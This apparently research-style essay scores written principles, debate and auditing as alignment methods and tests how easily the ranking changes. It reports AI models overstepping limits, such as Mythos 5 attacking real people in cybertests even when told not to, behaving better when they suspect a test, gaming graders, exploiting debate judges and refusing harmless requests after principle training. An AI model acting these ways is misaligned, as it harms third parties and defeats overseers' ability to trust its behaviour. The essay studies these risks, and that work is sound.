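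**Models may act differently when they believe they are being tested.** In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Researchers at the Institute then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60 percent of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5 in none.

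But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. The row is therefore a prediction that some of the good behaviour will disappear outside tests. Written principles get −2 because their supporting evidence comes from how models behave in tests. Debate gets −1 because judges could keep checking answers after the system goes into use, though they couldn't check everything it does. Auditing also gets −1 because a monitor might detect a suspicion that the model doesn't mention, but auditors still have to take many of their readings in staged situations.

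**Judges can be persuaded of false claims.** In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge a debate about which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the side that had used a trick.

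The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. They also told the debaters to use the tricks, so the study doesn't show that debaters would learn them in training. Liu and colleagues found a larger difference for speaking order. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories themselves.

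The shift in verdicts is an observation. Debate gets −2 because its training signal depends on the judge. The other two proposals get 0.

**Internal readings are incomplete.** Nobody knows how many episodes of grader awareness Anthropic's monitor missed. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the company's auditing, which includes more than internal readings, can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. This row is a prediction that the readings will miss something important in a more capable model. Auditing gets −2 because a missed warning defeats its purpose, and the other two proposals get 0 because they don't use the readings.

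**Written principles conflict or leave gaps.** A constitution might require a model to be honest and to protect people's privacy without settling what to do when it can't do both. No constitution can cover every situation. But training on Anthropic's constitution improved behaviour in dilemmas like the blackmail scenario, which it doesn't directly mention, so models can fill some gaps. Written principles therefore get −1, which is a prediction about harder cases. The other two proposals get 0, although judges and auditors also need some idea of what counts as bad behaviour.

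**The method is expensive or reduces capability.** Teaching a model written principles can be inexpensive. Kutasov and colleagues got one of their best results from 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of conversations in which a model advised people facing ethical dilemmas. But the training may make a model less useful. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small add-ons that make a model follow a constitution more closely. Increasing the add-ons' strength improved resistance to misuse but made the model less willing to help with harmless requests.

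Debate needs many human verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so 100,000 verdicts at that rate would cost $450,000, and experts would charge more. Auditing needs specialists and time, though its rating is based on an assumption rather than a measured cost. All three proposals get −1, and the row counts as an observation because the main costs already exist.

| Reason for doubt | Type | Written principles | Debate | Auditing |
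|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models learn to please the grader | Observation | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Models act differently in tests | Prediction | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Judges can be persuaded of false claims | Observation | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Internal readings are incomplete | Prediction | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Principles conflict or leave gaps | Prediction | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Costs money or capability | Observation | −1 | −1 | −1 |
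| **Total** | | **−6** | **−5** | **−4** |

Auditing ranks first, debate second and written principles last.

### How easily the ranking changes

The next table changes one thing at a time and leaves out the minus signs, so the lowest total still ranks first.

| Change | Written principles | Debate | Auditing | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 4 | |
| Double "please the grader" | 8 | 6 | 4 | None |
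| Double "act differently in tests" | 8 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Double "judges can be persuaded" | 6 | 7 | 4 | Debate falls to last |
| Double "readings are incomplete" | 6 | 5 | 6 | Debate moves to first |
| Double "principles conflict or leave gaps" | 7 | 5 | 4 | None |
| Double "costs money or capability" | 7 | 6 | 5 | None |
| Merge the first two rows | 4 | 4 | 4 | All three tie |
| Drop the cost row | 5 | 4 | 3 | None |
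| Drop both rows that count against every proposal | 3 | 3 | 2 | Principles and debate tie |
| Add supporting evidence | 4 | 4 | 3 | Principles and debate tie |
| Let a second rater change two cells | 6 | 4 | 5 | Debate moves to first |
| Use observations only | 3 | 4 | 1 | Debate falls to last |
| Use predictions only | 3 | 1 | 3 | Debate moves to first |

Weights matter most for the rows that count against a single proposal. Doubling the weight of incomplete readings adds two points to auditing and nothing to the others, so debate ranks first. A weight of 1.5 would leave the two tied. An analyst who thinks that missing one dangerous goal is much worse than losing a few debates could easily justify that weight.

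There is also a good case for merging the first two rows, because they may describe the same weakness. A model that has learned to produce what graders rate highly has an incentive to behave well whenever it detects signs that it is being scored. If the merged row keeps the worse of each proposal's two ratings, the penalty falls by two points for written principles and one for debate, and stays the same for auditing. The three proposals then tie, even though the assessment of the evidence hasn't changed.

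The two weaknesses probably overlap only partly. A model could recognise a test and behave better for some other reason, such as having read about similar tests. Averaging the two ratings instead of taking the worse one gives totals of 4, 4 and 3.5. Auditing still leads by half a point, which is too small a margin to guide a funding decision.

Dropping the cost row doesn't change the order of the proposals. But dropping every row that counts against all three would also remove the row on tests, where written principles rate worse than the other two. Without that row, written principles would tie with debate.

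Adding supporting evidence takes more judgment. The table gives written principles 2 points because the training reduced actual misbehaviour, at least in a fictional scenario. Debate gets 1 because the experiment improved people's answers but didn't train the debaters. Auditing gets 1 because the monitor found something that the model hadn't mentioned, but nobody knows how much it missed. Subtracting these points from the penalties still leaves auditing first, by one point.

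A different reading of the support could remove that lead. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, which found that debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) compared with a standard method. They also mention a study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. An analyst who gave the first study more weight might raise debate's support to 2, which would tie it with auditing at 3.

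The second rater changes two cells. Debate gets −1 instead of −2 for persuadable judges, because the measured effect was modest and came from debates chosen for their persuasiveness. Auditing gets −2 instead of −1 for test awareness, because readings from a staged situation may provide little evidence about a real one. Both changes are reasonable, and together they put debate ahead of auditing.

Other cells could also have changed the result. There are 293 ways to move two different ratings by one point each while keeping them between 0 and −2. Auditing stays alone in first place in 179 of them, ties for first in 78 and loses to debate in 36, so it loses sole possession of first place in almost two-fifths of the cases. These aren't probabilities, because real raters wouldn't change ratings at random.

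Auditing came first partly because its penalty from observations is only 1, compared with 3 for written principles and 4 for debate. On predictions alone, debate comes first. Researchers have run a controlled trial of how debate judges can be misled, but the main objection to auditing is still mostly a prediction about what the readings will miss. An analyst who gives less weight to predictions would therefore reward auditing for having been tested less.

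### What the rows show without the totals

Three of the six rows each count against only one proposal. Splitting "readings are incomplete" into "readings miss some goals" and "readings raise false alarms", with −2 for the first and −1 for the second, would raise auditing's total penalty to 5, tying it with debate. Only the first two rows compare all three proposals on a weakness other than cost. Across those two rows, the penalties total 4 for written principles, 2 for debate and 1 for auditing.

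Apart from cost, test awareness is the only weakness all three proposals share. It helps little in choosing between debate and auditing, which have the same rating, but it matters a great deal when combining proposals, because no pair avoids it. Written principles and debate also share the tendency to please graders. Combining either with auditing could cover that weakness, if the readings are good enough to detect it. Auditing also scores 0 for persuadable judges, but adding it to debate wouldn't stop a judge from being fooled.

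A model may also fail to act on principles it can state, a weakness that none of the six rows covers. Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the July incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its task. These indicated that the person it was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. As the number of additions grew, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

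This is a serious problem for written principles, because it isn't caused by a gap in the document or a conflict between two rules. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their training methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably been trained this way. A seventh row might give written principles −2, debate −1 and auditing 0. Debate gets −1 because a system could argue honestly and still act differently during a long task. The totals would become 8, 6 and 4. The order wouldn't change, but the gap between auditing and written principles would grow from two points to four.

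The experiment most likely to distinguish between the proposals would extend the one by Højmark and colleagues. Researchers could start with one model that has had no safety training and make three versions: one unchanged, one trained on written principles and one trained through debate. They would make two copies of each version and teach the two opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They would then measure how differently the two copies behave. In the original experiment, the difference was 78 percentage points for the late version of o3 and 16 for the early one.

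If training on principles works as its supporters hope, the difference should be much smaller in that version than in the unchanged one. Debate training might also reduce it, or increase it by giving the model more practice at pleasing a judge. Auditors could take part in the same experiment by using only internal readings to predict, before seeing any results, which versions are most sensitive to the grader's preferences. If they ranked the versions no better than chance, there would be observational evidence for the worry that the readings are incomplete.

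Some of the promises should be about things a constitution doesn't cover. Otherwise the documents in one condition would contradict its principles, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was following its developers or repeating its earlier training. Højmark and colleagues avoided a similar problem in other tests by using trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

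Their method has two advantages here. The researchers teach the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested. They also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

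The results could change several ratings at once. If training on principles nearly eliminated the difference, its rating for pleasing the grader might rise from −2 to 0, which would reduce its total penalty from 6 to 4, the same as auditing's. If the auditors also predicted the results accurately, auditing's rating for incomplete readings might improve to −1, which would reduce its total penalty to 3 and put it ahead again. A few months of this work would probably be more useful to a funder than further debate about the current ratings.
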